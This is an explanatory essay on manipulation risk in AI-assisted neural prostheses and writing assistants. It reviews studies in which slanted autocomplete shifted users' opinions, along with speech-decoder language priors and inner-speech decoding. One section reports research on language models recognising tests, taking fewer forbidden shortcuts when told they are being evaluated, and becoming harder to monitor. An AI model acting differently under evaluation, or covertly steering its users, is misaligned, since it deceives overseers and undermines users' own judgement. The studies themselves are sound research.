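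The two stories have identical scores, so no formula that uses only the scores can distinguish between them. Carroll and colleagues note that in their own examples, too, a different story with the same mathematics can make objectionable influence look desirable. They use the term "reward lock-in" for Charlie's predicament, in which a system holds a person to his earlier wishes. A stimulator that learned patient X's wishes during a euphoric month would work to keep her euphoric. Asking her again every few months might not help, because she would repeat the wishes the device had given her.

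They compare eight possible objectives and find that each either rewards influence people may not want or is too cautious to be much use. Their own proposal, one of the cautious ones, allows only "unambiguously desirable" policies, those that do at least as well as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have. If leaving the patient untreated scores 5 by both sets of wishes, only program B qualifies. If it scores 3, both programs qualify and the rule offers no way to choose between them. If she is so depressed that she wants to be left alone, and leaving her untreated scores 8 by her earlier wishes, the rule permits neither program and she stays ill. Psychiatrists would rightly reject that result. To distinguish a cure from a high, they need facts that the scores leave out, such as what she agreed to and whether she can still weigh a risk.

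### What counts as manipulation

Electrical pulses changed what the cured patient and the euphoric patient wanted, without anyone giving them a reason. Whether either case is manipulation depends on the definition, and no definition is settled even for manipulation by people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts existing definitions by whether they require an incentive, an intention, covertness or harm.

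Definitions of manipulation that require intent fit devices badly, since a stimulator with two thresholds, for example, has no plan. The 2023 paper suggests a weaker notion of intent, by which a system intends an effect if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the effect serves some objective. One version it reviews has four conditions: the system had alternatives, can observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefits from the result. A threshold rule fails the third condition because it predicts nothing. A large language model might meet all four, but researchers have no agreed way to check.

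Courts could look for the intention in people instead. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests imputing it from the designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's intention, or foreseeable effects. This would work against a company that tuned its suggestions to sell things, but less well when a self-learning device finds a strategy that nobody planned. The paper notes that intention becomes more complicated in such cases.

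A system's incentives are easier to find than its intentions. It has an incentive to influence its user if that would raise the score it trains on. To find such an incentive, engineers can diagram what affects what and look for a path from the software's actions through the user's wishes to the score. The typist's software has such a path, because its suggestions shape her habits, her habits determine what she accepts, and the software learns from what she accepts. A stimulator with fixed thresholds has no such incentive, because it has no training score. This method can catch a design fault before anyone uses the device, but software may not exploit a path that exists, and it may manipulate without one, for example by imitating manipulative text in its training data.

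Covertness means that the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, object to relying on it too heavily, because a guilt trip can be manipulative even when its target is fully aware of it. Covertness is also a poor test for implants, because patients don't feel each adjustment of the current, so all the adjustments are covert, including those that merely stop a tremor. It would be more useful to ask whether the patient knows what kinds of change the device can cause and can find out later what it did.

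A device can harm someone without having a mind. Under one definition in the 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues, an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it. But harm is not a reliable sign of manipulation, because an infected wound is also harmful and some manipulation may do good. The paper's example is an organ-donor form that registers people unless they object, which greatly increases registrations because people tend not to change a default.

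Bypassed judgement is the most suitable criterion for a neural prosthesis because it concerns what happens to the person, so it applies even to a device without intentions. Taken literally, though, it covers every mood stimulator and every antidepressant. Consent can narrow it. A patient uses her judgement when she agrees to a treatment that will raise her mood within a certain range, and the device manipulates her when it changes her wishes in ways she didn't agree to. Patient X never agreed to euphoria, so her case counts as manipulation. The woman at the funeral is a borderline case, because she probably wasn't thinking of grief when she consented.

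### Tests that could detect it

No instrument records whether an influence went through someone's judgement, so researchers have to infer it from comparisons.

The cleanest way to compare levels of assistance is to hold the neural evidence fixed and vary only the assistance. Nagarajan suggests running the same signals through the decoder alone, the decoder with completion, and the decoder with completion that accounts for uncertainty. If the same recording produces "I'm tired" with weak assistance and "I'm fine" with strong assistance, the assistance caused the difference. Researchers would still need to know what the speaker meant, which is easiest if they had asked her to say a particular sentence.

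Replaying recorded signals does not reveal how the assistance has already changed the user. If months of suggestions have taught the typist to start her sentences agreeably, every version of the software will reproduce that habit. The method also works better for devices that read brain signals than for stimulators, because a different pulse changes the brain signal that follows, so the recording is valid for only one step.

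Withdrawing the assistance and measuring again can reveal a habit of this kind. If the typist starts disagreeing with people again after a week without suggestions, the suggestions were probably making her more agreeable. If she doesn't, either the suggestions never affected her or their effect has lasted, and only a record of how she wrote before she got the software could show which is true. A drop in performance proves little by itself, because taking away a helpful aid, such as a pair of glasses, also makes performance worse.

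Full withdrawal is often impractical. It would leave Harrell unable to produce sentences, and it would bring back the symptoms of a patient with Parkinson's disease, which could lower her mood regardless of how the device had affected it. Nagarajan also recommends measuring an "assistance-dose curve", which shows how outcomes change as the amount of help varies. This is easier on the patient, but it can miss an effect that appears at the lowest dose and stays the same at higher ones.

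A neutral reference policy gives the comparison a more exact form. In the 2024 model by Carroll and colleagues, an AI system influences someone if her preferences develop differently than they would have under a policy that always does nothing:

P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

The left side is the probability of each possible sequence of her preferences over H steps with the system running, and the right side is the corresponding probability under the inactive policy. Researchers cannot observe one patient under both policies over the same period, so they have to compare groups, as experiments on writing suggestions do when they measure shifts in opinion, or alternate the two policies in one person.

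A prosthesis has no obvious neutral policy, or way of doing nothing. For a stimulator, it could be no current, constant current or medication alone. A speech BCI that does nothing leaves its user silent. Carroll and colleagues had the same difficulty in 2023 with systems that recommend posts, where the neutral policy could be random posts, the newest posts or no platform at all. The choice affects what the test can detect. If adaptive and constant stimulation make a patient equally impulsive, comparing them will show no difference. The test also detects all influence, good or bad, so it would flag stimulation that cures a patient as well as stimulation that makes them euphoric.

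Asking users is easier, and it respects their authority over their own words. A speech BCI could ask its user, right after a sentence, to rate how much it was her own. Researchers could also ask people in advance how they would like to change, and later whether they approve of how they did change. But people may agree with whatever the question suggests, and they may be wrong about what the software did. After a delay, they may not remember which word they had in mind. Euphoria would bias patient X's answer, so her psychiatrist should ask again once the stimulation has been back at its old setting for a while.

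Speech prostheses pose a further problem because users' answers may pass through the device being tested. If its language model favours polite sentences, it may soften a user's criticism of the device. A yes-or-no signal that bypasses the assistance layer, such as a blink or an eye movement, would avoid this for people who can still make one.

Finally, the device could log each intervention for an outside auditor, recording the decoder's evidence, the candidates, the amount of assistance, the final output and any correction by the user. The auditor could then look for changes too gradual for the user to notice, such as completions that become blander every month. However, the log would not show what the user meant, since she may leave a sentence uncorrected because it is right or because she is too tired to fix it. Auditors may also struggle to get access. Carroll and colleagues note that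 outsiders can rarely examine commercial recommender systems, whose owners have reason to fear the publicity if an auditor finds manipulation, and implant makers would have the same reason to fear an audit.

### An audit that a failing decoder could pass

An auditor with full access can still check the wrong property. Bindra (2026) demonstrates this in *When Certificates Fail*, a July 2026 audit of models that decode EEG, the brain's electrical activity recorded through the scalp. Bindra used public recordings to examine whether a mathematical safety certificate protects accuracy, whether training for one task damages other information in the signal, and whether a model reveals its user's identity.

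The certificate depends on a number L, an upper limit on how much the model's output scores can change per unit of change in its input. If a disturbance changes the input by no more than ε, the scores change by no more than L × ε. This bound alone does not guarantee that the answer stays correct. Suppose L × ε is 50 and the correct answer leads its nearest rival by 2 points. A disturbance could then change the answer and still satisfy the certificate.

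Nine people had imagined four kinds of movement in two recording sessions. Bindra trained a small neural network called EEGNet on one session and tested it on the other, where it got 59.4% of the trials right, against 25% by chance. An attack algorithm searched for small changes to the recordings that would reduce this accuracy the most. At ε = 0.25, accuracy fell by 25.7 percentage points, to about 34%. At ε = 1, it fell to about 3%. The certificate passed for all nine people at every ε. A stricter check, which counted a trial as safe only if the correct answer led by more than about √2 × L × ε, certified no trials at any ε above zero.

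Two older decoding methods, which had no certificate to pass, lost 33.5 and 24.4 points at ε = 0.25. These results show that the older methods are fragile too, but they don't support Bindra's conclusion that the gap between certificate and performance doesn't depend on the type of model. Part of the gap also arises because the certificate is loose. Its L is the product of limits for each layer of the network, which tends to be very high, and Bindra acknowledges that a tighter estimate might do better.

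Few patients will face an attacker who designs noise for their particular decoder, so the tests with more ordinary faults matter more to them. At the strongest setting, noise in the upper part of the beta range cut EEGNet's accuracy by 31.9 points, and loss of recording channels cut it by 28.7. Bindra added these faults after the software had cleaned the signal, so a real device might do better or worse. Artefacts that mislead stimulators are also a problem for the clinical trials.

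Bindra tested for lost information by comparing models trained only to classify movements with models that also had to reconstruct the original signal. Rewarding an accurate waveform reduced the waveform error by 0.113 but increased the error in the frequency spectrum by 1.75 on a logarithmic scale. Classification accuracy fell from 49.4% to 47.8%. Rewarding an accurate spectrum reduced the spectral error by 2.22 but lost the waveform gains. An adaptive stimulator follows the strength of a rhythm, so an engineer who checked only the waveform could approve a model that had damaged the information the stimulator needs.

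The privacy test used recordings of 15 people and a model trained only to recognise their emotions. A simple classifier used the model's internal representation to identify which person a recording came from, and was right 48.1% of the time, against 6.7% by chance. The recordings came from a session the classifier had not trained on. When Bindra shuffled the identity labels, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. Deleting the 12 most revealing directions in the representation reduced the accuracy by 18 points but left it far above chance. Bindra used only three random seeds, too few for a conventional claim of statistical significance, but the difference is very large. A log of processed brain data could therefore be used to identify a patient even without her name.

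Bindra presents the certificate result as an analogue of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well under inspection while pursuing a different goal. The comparison is strained, since EEGNet has only 2,484 adjustable parameters and no strategy. The audit also did not involve implants, an assistance layer or a user whom a device could steer. Still, the result gives regulators good reason to ask exactly which property a certificate guarantees.

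### Software that can recognise a test

All these tests assume that software behaves the same way when it is being tested as in daily use. A threshold rule does, and a small model that only ranks words most likely does too. This is less certain when the assistance layer is a large language model. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, adds that in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs.

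A model sometimes behaves differently when it considers whether it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) describes a quick experiment with another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2. Adding one line to a task, saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, reduced the share of runs in which the model took a forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for its predecessor (57% without the line and 53% with it).

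A test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models at OpenAI and found that all of them did worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. A correct description moved the results in the opposite direction from a false one.

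These experiments involved software agents, not prostheses, but the same problem would arise in a speech device that contains a large language model. Clinics tend to test such devices with standard sentences, and a model that recognised them might complete them more cautiously than it would complete a private conversation at home. Researchers could prevent the model from recognising the test by replaying signals from the user's ordinary conversations, though these are the recordings she has most reason to keep private.

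## Controlled experiments: do writing suggestions change what people think?

Writing suggestions are easier to test for steering than an implant is, because researchers can withhold them from volunteers without harming anyone.

### How a suggestion gets its slant

Predictive text suggests a phrase by picking a likely next word, adding it to the text and repeating the step. Its language model learned which words are likely from other people's writing, so it favours what they tend to say. Suppose that after "My new carer is", the model gives "lovely" a 30% chance and "rough" a 20% chance (invented figures). Software that shows only the most likely word will suggest "lovely" every time. A modest difference in the training text then produces a consistent bias towards praise in the suggestions, even though nobody intended it.

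The slant can also be cultural. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026), a study of AI-generated voices for communication aids, cites evidence that writing assistants can shift a text's intended meaning towards conventional views and flatten its style.

### From captions to opinions

Early experiments measured what people wrote but not whether their beliefs changed. In 2020, Kenneth Arnold and colleagues found that people wrote shorter and more predictable image captions when they used predictive text. Their earlier work on reviews had found that the mood of the suggestions could carry over into the writing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether writers' opinions also changed.

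Researchers recruited 1,506 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone wrote at least five sentences in reply to a mock Reddit post asking whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote unaided. The rest received suggestions from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, which had been given hidden instructions to argue that social media was good (508 people) or bad (491). A suggestion appeared about a second and a half after the writer paused, and the writer could accept it one word at a time.

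Another 500 people then judged the opinion in each sentence. Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. On a scale from −1 to 1, each assistant moved the average post by about 0.29, or half a standard deviation.

Convenience explains some of this shift. People who finished in under 160 seconds moved by 0.38, while those who took four to six minutes moved by 0.20. But the slower writers had plenty of time to write five sentences of their own, and the assistant still affected what they said.

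The effect on opinions was smaller. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The standardised effect was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 in the opposite direction for the critical one. An effect of 0.22 means that a randomly chosen person from the favourable group would hold a more favourable view than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the assistant had no effect.

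Few writers noticed the slant. Of those who already agreed with the assistant, 10% said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable.

Jakesch and colleagues did not measure participants' opinions before the task. They asked afterwards what participants had originally thought, but the assistant had slightly shifted those answers too. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups sound, but it can't show how much any one person's opinion changed.

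### Two larger experiments, and warnings that failed

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues, several of them from the 2023 team, filled that gap with *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). The paper's two experiments had 2,582 participants in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

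In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. A control group had no help. Another group received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all favouring the tests. A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments, then wrote without suggestions. Compared with the control group, the group that received suggestions ended up nearly half a point more favourable to testing on a five-point scale.

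The suggestions also shifted people's opinions more than the list did. New information can't be the whole explanation, because the list supplied arguments too. However, people given the list read the arguments before they started writing, while the others saw them as they wrote, so the larger shift could be due to the timing or to the act of writing with the software.

About 30% of the people who were shown suggestions accepted none of them, and their opinions shifted too. This subgroup isn't a random sample, because its members chose to refuse the suggestions. But in the 2023 experiment, writers who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the same was true here, the people who refused everything probably already leaned against the assistant's position, which would tend to make any shift toward it look smaller.

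For the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied suggestions with a liberal or conservative slant, depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued by arguing that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People who saw such suggestions moved from their earlier positions towards the assistant's, and the control group did not. About three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

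The researchers warned some of these participants beforehand that the assistant was biased, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, in Scientific American, quotes Mor Naaman, a senior member of the team: "nothing helped". Williams-Ceci had expected the warnings to work because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation.

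Slanted suggestions may be harder to resist than false ones. A reader who learns that a claim is false can discard it, but the suggestion about the death penalty is a real argument that many lawyers would make, and a warning about bias doesn't supply the arguments the assistant left out. The team wonders whether a warning beside each suggestion would work better but hasn't tested it. A maker of speech devices therefore has little reason to think that a notice in the manual protects anyone. The result also counts against defining manipulation as covert influence, since the influence persisted despite being disclosed.

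### Reactive writing

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) investigated how writing suggestions change people's views. They had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then played each session back and asked what the writer had been thinking at each pause. The interviews suggested that the change happens in three steps.

1. The suggestion captures attention. It arrives while the writer is still working out what to say, and reading it replaces that work. One participant said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."
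2. The writer checks it for agreement. The question changes from "What do I think?" to "Do I agree with this?", which is much easier to answer. A man or woman who had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media accepted several criticisms because they "weren't wrong".
3. The writer makes it personal, by rewording the suggestion or adding an example from their own life. The assistant's choice of subject usually survives the editing.

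Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing. Participants felt in control throughout because they could reject or change any suggestion, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant presented. Even a participant who argued against the suggestions was writing about subjects the assistant had introduced.

The researchers then analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Writers with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only 7.5% sooner, partly because they spent time reading suggestions. Those with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and those with the favourable one wrote more about connecting with people around the world. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds of that topic appearing in the essay by 3.97, and the odds of it appearing in text the writers had composed themselves by 1.65.

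Those two ratios probably overstate the influence. The assistant continued whatever the writer had begun, so a person already writing about addiction would see more suggestions about addiction. The difference between the two assistants is better evidence, because writers were randomly assigned to them. The analysis uses the same sessions that Jakesch and colleagues collected, so it helps explain the 2023 result but is not a replication of it.

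The model also doesn't establish why opinions moved afterwards. Williams-Ceci lists three possibilities: people adjusted their stated views to fit what they had written, they inferred their views from it, or one side's arguments came to mind more easily. The last fits reactive writing well and, if correct, would be a reason to show people arguments from both sides. According to Science News, Naaman takes a simpler precaution and writes down his own thoughts before he asks an AI for help. This would be laborious for someone who types with their eyes, because they would have to enter that first draft letter by letter.

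### How far the results carry

Together, the experiments are strong evidence that a slanted assistant can shift people's stated opinions within a single sitting. The effect of an ordinary keyboard's suggestions over a year is much less clear.

The researchers made their assistants far more one-sided than most commercial software. In the 2023 study, GPT-3 tended to produce text that agreed with writers who argued firmly for the other side, so the team added a second hidden instruction to keep its suggestions on the intended side. Of its full-sentence suggestions, 86% took that side. An ordinary assistant's suggestions would more often match its user's views. But participants used the assistants only once, for a few minutes, whereas people use predictive text every day. Nobody knows whether small effects add up over months or fade between uses. The 2023 team thought the shift in their participants'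 views was probably temporary, but neither study followed people for long enough to check.

The choice of topic also matters. Jakesch and colleagues chose social media partly because few people have firm views about it. The death penalty is a harder test, but many participants may not have thought much about fracking. People's views about their own pain or family rest on experience, so a stock phrase could be less likely to change them.

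The participants were paid and had a reason to finish quickly, so they are a poor model for someone writing a careful letter. They may be a better model for a person using a speech device while a listener waits, who also has a reason to accept a sentence that is nearly right.

The three studies also share several authors and much of their method. A replication by an independent group using an unmodified commercial assistant would be more informative than another large sample from the same platform.

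### People who speak through suggestions

Without suggestions, people who rely on communication aids may not get to say something at all. *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* (2023) tested SpeakFaster, a system that expands heavily abbreviated text into full phrases. In a simulation, it saved 57% more movements than an ordinary predictive keyboard. Two people with ALS who typed with their eyes wrote 29% to 60% faster with it than with their usual methods. Nineteen people without disabilities, typing by hand on a phone, also saved keystrokes, but their overall speed changed little. Reading a suggestion takes about as long for everyone, so suggestions help most when typing each letter takes a lot of time or effort.

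Writing slowly also makes suggestions harder to avoid. One interviewee in the reactive writing study typed fast enough to stop them from appearing. A person who writes 10 words a minute selects roughly one letter a second. The 2023 assistant showed a suggestion about a second and a half after the writer paused, so one would appear whenever a letter took slightly longer than usual to select. At five words a minute, a suggestion would appear at nearly every letter.

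In *The less I type, the better* (Valencia, Cave and colleagues, 2023), 12 users of communication aids tried using a language model to extend short replies, answer questions about themselves and ask for help. They expected it to save time and effort, but thought it important that the phrases match their own style.

Under time pressure, some users will give up control for speed. Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues (2024), in *Why So Serious?*, interviewed seven users about humour and had five of them try four joke-writing tools in staged conversations. One tool wrote a complete joke based on the recent conversation, and users could only accept it or ask for another. Although this tool gave them the least control, three of the four people who rated its effectiveness did so favourably, because a joke that comes late is no use. But one participant, who normally reacts at once to what people say,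 found it hard to wait for a suggestion that might not match the joke already in mind. Another read the suggestions and then typed a different joke. The study was too small to estimate how many users would give up control for speed.

The most detailed record comes from Tobias Weinberg, a researcher at Cornell Tech who has typed to communicate for more than a decade. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) describes how he logged seven months of his own conversations, trained a language model on them, and used its suggestions for three months. He accepted text from it in 153 of 6,564 messages, most often a single word. He rated his control over his voice at 3.94 out of 5.

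His diary is less reassuring than the rating. Much as the reactive writers did, he sometimes accepted a suggestion because it was accurate, even though he hadn't intended to say it. Over time he noticed the model "subtly steering dialogue in specific directions", towards familiar subjects and vocabulary. While rushing through an airport, he rejected all 130 suggestions it offered. It also brought up his religious background when he was introducing himself to academics. People read his screen as he types, and they sometimes mistook a suggestion he hadn't yet accepted for his own words. A friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me."

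Personal training data therefore replaced the internet's average with Weinberg's own past, but did not remove the slant. He and his colleagues also edited that past, leaving out swearing and dark humour because he didn't trust the model to use them at the right moment. He had already begun censoring himself while the app was logging him, and once went back to an ordinary notes app to complain about a neighbour. This is a problem for any plan to audit speech devices through their logs, since logging may change what people are willing to say.

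Weinberg types about 31 words a minute on a full phone keyboard, so ignoring a suggestion takes him little effort. It takes slower typists more, particularly late in the day. In *It's Complicated*, a paper on how to evaluate AI communication aids, Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026) propose that software could offer longer predictions as users tire, since they may then be more willing to accept them. This would spare users real physical effort, but it would also give the software the most influence over their words when they are least able to check them. Frisch and colleagues recommend that users review their logs and rate how accurate each assisted message was and how much control they kept, which might reveal whether this happens.

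None of these studies measured whether the suggestions changed their users' opinions, and no published experiment appears to have done so for people who rely on communication aids. The effect could be larger for them than for the Prolific volunteers, because they see more suggestions and refusing them takes more effort. It could also be smaller, because many have years of practice at keeping their own wording when a machine suggests something else. Weinberg, for example, rejected nearly all of his model's suggestions.

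Small samples make this hard to test in people who use communication aids. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.22, an experiment that compares two groups needs about 325 people in each, and the studies of communication aids described here had between one and 12 users. Testing the same people with and without suggestions would require fewer, but probably still more than most of these projects could recruit. Such an experiment could also be unethical. Jakesch and colleagues could slant a stranger's writing assistant for six minutes and explain the experiment afterwards, but doing the same to somebody's only means of speech would make them say things they didn't choose to say in front of their family. A safer experiment would vary how often an unslanted assistant makes suggestions, with the user's agreement, and collect opinions through a separate yes-or-no signal that the assistant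 can't complete.

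## Laboratory tests of devices that complete speech and movement

Unlike predictive text, which leaves the choice of words to the user, a speech BCI picks the words itself, and the user sees them afterwards. In the laboratory, researchers can tell volunteers what to say or where to move, so they know what each person intended and can compare the device's output with it.

### From brain signal to sentence

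Willett, Kunz and colleagues (2023), in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, gave an early demonstration with a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly because of ALS. Her device worked in four steps:

1. Electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that controls the face and mouth picked up the activity of nearby neurons as she tried to speak.
2. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network converted that activity into a probability for each phoneme, the basic sounds that make up words.
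3. A language model with a vocabulary of 125,000 words combined those probabilities with its language prior.
4. The most probable sentence appeared on a screen and changed as she went on, until she pressed a button to finish it.

She averaged 62 words a minute. Her word error rate, the share of words the device got wrong through substitutions, insertions or omissions, was 23.8%. Casey Harrell's device follows the same plan but has two more language models at the end, which turn the words into the most likely English sentence. In Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024), *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, more than eight months after surgery, his word error rate on prompted sentences was 2.5%.

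### When the likely word wins

The third step approximates Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining new evidence with prior expectations:

P(sentence | signal) ∝ P(signal | sentence) × P(sentence)

The first factor on the right measures how well the brain signal fits a candidate sentence, and the second is the language prior. Suppose a woman tries to say "I can't come on Friday". The signal fits "can't" three times as well as "can", but the language model gives "can" ten times the probability in that position (both figures are invented). The weights are 1 × 10 for "can" and 3 × 1 for "can't", so the probability of "can" is 10/13, or about 77%. The device outputs "I can come on Friday", which reverses her meaning.

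The device is working as designed. If both estimates are accurate, "can" will be right in about 77% of such cases, and ignoring the prior would cause more mistakes overall. But a device that uses the prior makes most of its mistakes when people say something unexpected, and a paralysed person probably has more reason to say "can't" than the people whose sentences trained the language model.

Trying again may not help. If her second attempt produces the same signal and the device treats it separately, the output will be "can" again. If the device pooled her attempts, the evidence for "can't" would be 9 to 1 after two, still slightly too weak to change the output, and 27 to 1 after three, enough to give "can't" a probability of 73%. She would do better to say "Friday is impossible" or spell the word out.

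Willett and colleagues' results show how much a speech device's accuracy can depend on its language model. Their neural network got 19.7% of phonemes wrong before they applied the language model. If those errors were independent, a four-phoneme word would come out entirely right only about 42% of the time, far less often than in the finished system. The researchers later reprocessed the recordings with a better language model. The phoneme error rate was still 19.7%, but the word error rate fell by 27%, from 23.8% to 17.4%, without any new information from the brain.

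Willett and colleagues concluded that good decoding did not depend too heavily on the language model, because the decoded phonemes often made sense on their own. This conclusion is fair for whole sentences, which a language model could not have guessed unaided. It is less reassuring for a word like "can't", whose meaning depends on a brief final sound.

### Errors that read well

Without a language model, a speech prosthesis usually makes obvious mistakes. If a woman using one tries to say "I can't come on Friday" and the screen shows "I kam come on Friday", her listener will ask what she meant. A language model turns most mistakes into real words in a plausible order, so a better model leaves fewer errors but makes the remaining ones harder to notice. If the screen shows "I can come on Friday", her listener has no reason to question it. She can catch the error only if she notices the missing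 "'t" while concentrating on speaking.

The word error rate gives errors that reverse a user's meaning the same weight as harmless ones. Dropping the "not" from "do not resuscitate" counts as one error, and so does writing "a" instead of "the". A device's average word error rate could therefore improve while the device reverses its users' meaning just as often.

Fluent errors can also mislead researchers. When Harrell talked freely, Card and colleagues had no script to compare with the output. They worked out what he had meant in 925 of 1,189 sentences by asking him, considering the context and examining the phoneme probabilities, and found a word error rate of 3.7%. Context is a weak check here because the language model chose words that were likely to fit together. But in one session Harrell confirmed what he had meant in all 43 sentences, and the word error rate was 2.5%. This suggests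 that the other checks had not hidden many errors, although that session had only about 22 wrong words, too few to estimate how often the device changes his meaning.

### Inner speech

Users of these devices have to try to speak, which is tiring for people with weak muscles. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues tested whether the same electrodes pick up inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves. Four people with implants, including Harrell, took part.

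The researchers first had participants attempt, imagine, hear or silently read seven short words. In the woman from the 2023 study, a simple classifier identified 97.9% of the words she tried to say aloud and 72.6% of those she imagined saying. Guessing would have identified about 14%. In another woman, the classifier identified 80.0% of the words she tried to say and 92.1% of those she heard. The brain activity for inner speech mostly looked like a weaker version of the activity for attempted speech.

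Three of the participants then imagined whole sentences. After training on inner speech, the device decoded these sentences in real time, with word error rates of 14% to 33% for a 50-word vocabulary. A decoder trained only on attempted speech also decoded imagined sentences above chance in all three people, so an ordinary speech BCI could pick up words that its user never meant to say.

Those participants were imagining sentences on request. To test whether the device would also pick up private inner speech, Kunz and colleagues asked two people to count shapes of a particular colour, without telling them how. The researchers used a model that could output only numbers and treated each one independently, because an ordinary language model might have turned noise into "one, two, three", a common sequence. The decoded numbers still tended to rise during each trial, which suggests that the device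 was picking up the counting.

Free thought was much harder to decode. When participants thought about something like a favourite film quote, the output was mostly gibberish with a few plausible phrases. The researchers did not publish these phrases because they could not tell whether the phrases reflected what anyone was thinking. A language model can produce a plausible phrase from noise, so a leaked phrase could embarrass someone who never thought it.

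Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. The first trains the decoder on both attempted and inner speech but labels inner speech as silence. The decoder can learn the difference because brain activity carries a "motor-intent" signal that separates trying to speak from imagining it. On recorded data, the decoder trained this way produced almost no output during inner speech, and its accuracy on attempted speech stayed about the same. They have not yet tried it in real time.

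The second safeguard is for devices that decode inner speech on purpose. The device outputs nothing until the user imagines a keyword that unlocks it. In real-time tests with one participant, it identified whether she had imagined the keyword with 98.75% accuracy, or one mistake per 80 trials. That figure includes both missed keywords, which delay the user by a few seconds, and false detections, which could broadcast a private thought. The device also has to process inner speech continuously to find the keyword, so the lock protects the user more from listeners than from whoever holds the recordings.

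### Words the user means to say

These findings complicated a debate in the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal, in October 2026. In *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, Sankaran and Chiong (2026) distinguish articulatory decoding, which reads commands for the lips, tongue and jaw, from semantic decoding, which reads activity in the wider brain network that represents meaning. A bilingual person's concept of a woman is much the same in English and Chinese, but saying the word takes different movements in each language. They argue that articulatory signals usually accompany a deliberate attempt to speak, whereas semantic signals also occur when someone watches a film or thinks privately.

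Sankaran and Chiong reject the simple rule of allowing the first kind of decoding and banning the second. They do so partly because of Kunz and colleagues' results and partly because a stroke can destroy the speech motor cortex and leave a person with no usable articulatory signals. They want researchers to study communicative intent directly, by testing whether a decoder trained on words people mean to say also picks up words they don't mean to say.

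Two replies accept the distinction but argue that it is incomplete. Ienca (2026), in *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy*, notes that recordings from a speech BCI might reveal cognitive decline or a response to medication even if no one decodes a sentence. *Promises but Also Perils* argues that a good original purpose does not determine how people will use the technology later. Neither objection undermines communicative intent as a test of what a device should say aloud.

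The distinction also affects how much of a sentence is the user's own. Semantic decoding recovers only the gist, so software has to supply the wording. If a user wants to say that he wants no visitors today, the device could produce a warm apology or a curt refusal, and neither would be a decoding error. Articulatory decoding stays closer to his words but also reproduces his slips. If he attempts "Tuesday" when he means "Thursday", a language model that corrects the day from context replaces the word he attempted with the one he meant. Sankaran and Chiong think prospective users should help decide how aggressively such software corrects them.

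### Copilots for movement

AI can complete a movement in much the same way as a sentence. *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee et al., 2025) tested this at the University of California, Los Angeles, with three people who had no motor impairment and a man who was paralysed from the waist down. Each wore a cap that recorded EEG. A decoder turned the recordings into movements of a cursor or robotic arm, which an AI "copilot" helped to complete. The copilot increased the paralysed man's rate of hitting targets on a screen 3.9-fold.

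According to Carle Illinois College of Medicine's *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis*, the copilot inferred intent from the decoder's current output, the history of control, the dynamics of the task, and information about the surroundings, such as video of the robotic arm. A vision model searched the camera image for small cubes and for crosses marking where to put them. The participant chose a block by steering the arm towards it. Once the arm came within 2.54 cm of the block, the software made it pick the block up without requiring confirmation. The arm also put the block down automatically when it came near a cross.

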